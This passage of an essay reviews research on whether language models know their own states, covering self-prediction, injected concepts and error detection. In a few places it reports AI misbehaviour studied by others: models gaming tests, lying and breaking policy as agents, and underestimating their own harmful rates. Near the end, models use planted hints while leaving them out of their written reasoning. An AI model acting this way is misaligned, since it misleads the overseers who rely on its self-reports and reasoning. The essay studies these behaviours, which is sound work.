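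Experiments within a single species provide better evidence of separate capacities, because they can change one capacity without changing another. The memory task impaired people's confidence without impairing their perception, and people who can detect their mistakes still invent reasons for their choices. Even confidence may not be a single capacity. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* compared how efficiently people monitored their vision and their memory. Whether people who were good at one were also good at the other depended on the tasks used. If monitoring were one general faculty, the two abilities should have been associated whatever the task.

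## Experiments on self-knowledge in language models

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, which is full of accounts of remembering, hesitating and changing one's mind. A model could therefore describe its own uncertainty convincingly without using any information about its internal states. Even a correct self-description may not be evidence of self-knowledge. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" may have learned the phrase in training without inspecting anything. A test of self-knowledge has to show that the model's report would have been different if the state it describes had been different.

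### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a model has access to itself that an onlooker lacks, it should predict its own behaviour better than an equally well-informed onlooker can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*, using models that are now long outdated. They asked Llama 70B questions such as what the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. If it would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of the Llama model's behaviour.

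On tasks that neither model had practised, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o, so the gap wasn't due to one model being the better predictor. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

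Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

They suggest that a model does this by simulating itself, working out the answer it would give and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of their answers or the tone of a film review they would write, since a model can't compose a whole review before producing its first word. Like Byrne's rule, under which people find out what they believe by considering the world, self-simulation doesn't require the thinker to inspect a belief.

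The advantage of self-prediction disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would abandon its answer if asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found that models had no advantage in reporting their own knowledge of language. A model that gives "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here" has, in one sense, learned a rule of grammar. They compared such probabilities with models' answers to direct questions about which sentences were grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Lindsey reports Song and colleagues' argument that models predict one another better the more alike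 they are, and that a model is most like itself. This could explain the earlier result too, since Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways.

Two studies from 2026 also count against a general advantage in self-prediction. One of them, *Would this change your answer?*, describes training two models of about eight billion parameters to judge claims about their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

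The broader study, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, gaming a test and lying. In one evaluation, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with what the models did, averaged over all the evaluations. A perfect prediction would score 1.

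| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

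In tests of whether models break a policy while working as agents, about 97 per cent of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the model, so the models had something to learn about themselves. Yet asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of small models, though the study couldn't rule out a slight improvement. When the behaviour was harmful, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

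Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the models' behaviour, so their self-descriptions were partly out of date. A model would have to reach a fixed point, where training on its own record no longer changes its behaviour, to describe itself accurately after such training.

These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results differ because of what a model computes in a single pass through its network. It computes its next word in one pass, so training can teach it to report a feature of that word. But it doesn't compute in any single pass how often it gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations.

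### Describing a habit acquired in training

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing it. When they asked a model trained on risky choices about its attitude to risk, it described itself as risk-seeking. The model could not have inferred this from general knowledge of AI systems, because most models don't have the habit.

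Dillon Plunkett and colleagues made the answer even harder to guess by training GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, as a house-hunter might weigh price against garden size. According to Lindsey, the models then reported the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. The reports may still have come from stored facts about the models, much as a person can know that she is left-handed without monitoring her hands.

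Such self-descriptions can track successive changes in a model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that training had made broadly harmful rated themselves as more harmful than before, then as less harmful after further training corrected them.

A simple mechanism might produce both a model's habit and its description of that habit. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small edit to a model, such as adding one fixed pattern to its internal activity, can produce much the same self-awareness as full fine-tuning. A pattern that represents risk-taking could make a model both choose risky gambles and describe itself as "risky". The description would be correct and would change with the pattern, but the model would not have observed its own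 habit.

A model can also learn to follow constraints while getting worse at stating them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to avoid certain ingredients when it wrote about dishes. Its compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for stating the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model failed specifically at listing the constraints on request. Another form of self-report predicted which ingredients it would avoid more accurately than a probe of its internal activity did.

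### Planting a concept in a model's activity

The most direct way to test whether a report depends on an internal state is to change the state and leave the text alone. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word. Lindsey used this to plant concepts in several of Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record the model's activity as it prepares to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference serves as a pattern for the concept of bread.
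2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activity, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activity on some trials and not on others.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and makes the report before it mentions the concept.

The last condition matters because a model that had already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The standard versions of the models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain its successes. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without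 explaining the set-up, the model appeared to notice the concept in two of 50 trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had planted the concept of bread in its activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it invented a reason for having thought of bread. Planting an unrelated concept, or planting the right one after the word, had much less effect. The model seems to compare what it said with a trace of what it was about to say, much as a fly compares what it sees with a copy of its motor command. A planted trace can fool the model, as Bell's artificial pulses fooled the electric fish.

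Outside researchers can't alter Claude's internal activity, so they have repeated the first experiment on models whose inner workings are public. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs that Qwen and Llama models can detect injected thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B and a large Qwen model detected some injections without any false alarms. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, whose training stages are public, false alarms stopped at the stage where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

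Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma failed to report some injections because of how it had been trained to respond. When they removed the pattern of activity that leads the model to refuse requests, it detected 63.8 per cent of injections instead of 10.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent.

### What the model detects

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models detect that a concept has been planted in their internal activity, but not which concept it is. Both models they tested guessed "apple" most often when they were wrong, and the wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the planted concepts. The right guesses can be explained more simply, because a model with "bread" planted in its activity tends to talk about bread.

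In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models detect tampering. They added trials that left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections too. When manipulation through the prompt was added as a third answer option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models respond to anything irregular.

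This objection is strong against the claim that models recognise injections as such, but weaker against the claim that they monitor themselves. A prompt about an obsession may well put a model in an unusual state, so "my state is unusual" would be true on both kinds of trial. The self-checking thermostat, too, was monitoring itself before its spare sensor showed which part had failed. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might not identify the source of a disturbance. More fundamentally, they argue that a rule could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large, without anything in the rule representing a state as a state.

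In another kind of experiment, researchers label sentences according to a language model's internal activity and ask the model to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers that received only the words did as well as the model, so success in the task doesn't require access to the model's internal states.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked inside three public models as they reported on themselves. Each model saw ten marked words and had to name the one where a researcher had injected a concept, or answer "none". The models named the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, though the researchers had chosen concepts that the models located well. One small group of components mainly controlled whether a model reported an injection, and one or two components in a later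 layer mainly controlled which word it named. Zou and colleagues put activity from an injection at one word into the first group, and activity from an injection at another word into the later components. The models named the second word about 38 to 40 per cent of the time and the first only 3 to 5 per cent.

This is some evidence that a separate process governs reports, but the information that process uses may be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tampered with one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one from the model's activity at the point where it answers. Early in the training of a large public model, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. Even before training,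 when the network's connections were random, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. A network can therefore carry information about a disturbance to itself long before it can report it, and learning to report this one fact doesn't imply that it can observe its own workings in general.

A state can influence a language model without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a planted pattern representing pain changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. Training could teach the model to name the state without error. Without that training, models almost never reported it more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

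In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied which of a model's states reach its reports. According to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they measured how strongly each pattern of activity tends to affect what the model later says. They found that the model can report and flexibly use a limited set of patterns, but not most of its processing. These patterns can be about bread or Paris, so a pattern the model can report isn't necessarily a representation of the model's own state.

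### Finding mistakes and correcting them

Judging whether one's own answers are right is a different ability from reporting a planted concept, and Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied it directly. As Lindsey summarises their work, larger models gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities when the options came in a suitable format, meaning that about 80 per cent of the answers they rated 80 per cent likely were right. Models could also learn to predict whether they knew an answer. Lindsey adds that one Claude model seemed to use separate mechanisms to recognise a familiar name and to retrieve facts about it. This recognition resembles the human feeling of knowing a name before it comes to mind, and it can mislead in the same way when the name is familiar but the facts are missing.

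Detecting a mistake is also different from locating or correcting it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures the three separately and concludes that detection depends on a model's architecture. A Claude model detected only 10 per cent of its own errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 detected 82 per cent. Detection rates like these can't be used to rank the models' self-monitoring without their false-alarm rates, because a model that doubted everything would detect all its errors. The paper also proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct than the shallow ones weaker models make.

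A system can also lose accuracy by replacing the answers it doubts. The informative monitor in the cat-and-dog example flagged 15 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Withholding all 23 raised accuracy on the remaining answers, but replacing them helps only if more than 8 of the replacements are right. That depends on how well the system does the task on a second attempt, not on how good the monitor is.

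Prompting can help models correct their own mistakes. Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, told two models of about eight billion parameters to plan, monitor and evaluate their work in separate steps, and successful self-corrections tripled. The models did the checking, but the researchers told them to check and set the order of the steps, so the result is little evidence of whether models would check their work unprompted. More capable models may not need this help.

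### When to call it introspection

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan (2025) proposed an undemanding definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. Their example is a model that infers its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, from the style of a sentence it has just written. But when a model explains how it composed a poem, they think it is probably imitating how people talk about writing.

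Song and colleagues replied that anyone who read the sentence could make the same inference. They require a self-report to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same resources or fewer. The temperature case fails this test, since models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated other models', according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). It also fails Lindsey's test, which excludes anything a model could learn by reading its own output.

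The stricter test depends on what the third party is allowed to see. A model that detects a concept a researcher has planted has an advantage over someone who sees only the text, since the text doesn't reveal the planting. But someone who can read the model's activity can use the probe of Rubin and colleagues, which takes little compute and beat the model at its own task. People have rarely faced a competitor who could read their internal activity, so no one defining privileged access had to specify whether such a competitor counts.

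Singh and colleagues require not only privileged access but also a state that represents another state, which is close to metarepresentation. They think only evidence about a model's internal organisation could establish that it has such a state. Lindsey grants that the injection experiments don't directly demonstrate one. But on Proust's view, a system can monitor itself without one, so a model might fail to meet Singh and colleagues' standard and still have the kind of metacognition that guides a monkey's choices.

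### Arguments about epistemic agency

Few of the arguments over whether language models are epistemic agents depend on these experiments. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that they are, starting from what the models plainly do:

1. Language models answer questions.
2. Answering a question, as opposed to making a noise that happens to fit, involves knowing things.
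3. Whoever knows something believes it.
4. Therefore language models have knowledge and beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever reply to the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people do too. They don't mention a self-model in their argument. The second step is the weak one, because a follower of Brandom would say that a parrot's "That's red" also looks like an answer. A language model is harder to dismiss than the parrot because it can usually say what follows from "red" and what "red" rules out.

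Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) take the opposite side in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*. They borrow Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth, and argue that a system built to produce plausible text has no concern for whether the text is true. Even perfect introspection would not give it that concern. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already raised a difficulty for this argument, since keeping track of what is true may be one of the best ways to predict text. Developers also now train models on whether their answers are correct. A critic can reply that the developers, not the models, care about correctness, as Horibe and Suzuki would say of any goal that comes from outside.

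In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn (2025) argue that to assert something, a speaker must produce statements whose function is to describe the world, and others must be able to sanction the speaker for getting it wrong. They think some fine-tuned models may meet the first condition but that none meets the second. A self-model could help a speaker keep track of what she has claimed, but it wouldn't make her answerable for it. The argument also concerns assertion rather than knowledge, and someone who never asserts anything can still know that it is raining.

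In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan argues that we can speak of belief in the full sense only where a system can check what it takes to be true against the world, and that a model that only continues text can't do this. Models that search, run programs and read the results partly meet this condition because they receive new inputs from outside.

Self-knowledge does matter to whether language models can reason critically in Burge's sense, which requires a thinker to review her reasons as her own. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give them material for such a review, but the written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. A model can't assess a hint's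 influence by rereading reasoning that omits it. People who justify choices they never made have the same difficulty, but they still know which face is in the photograph.
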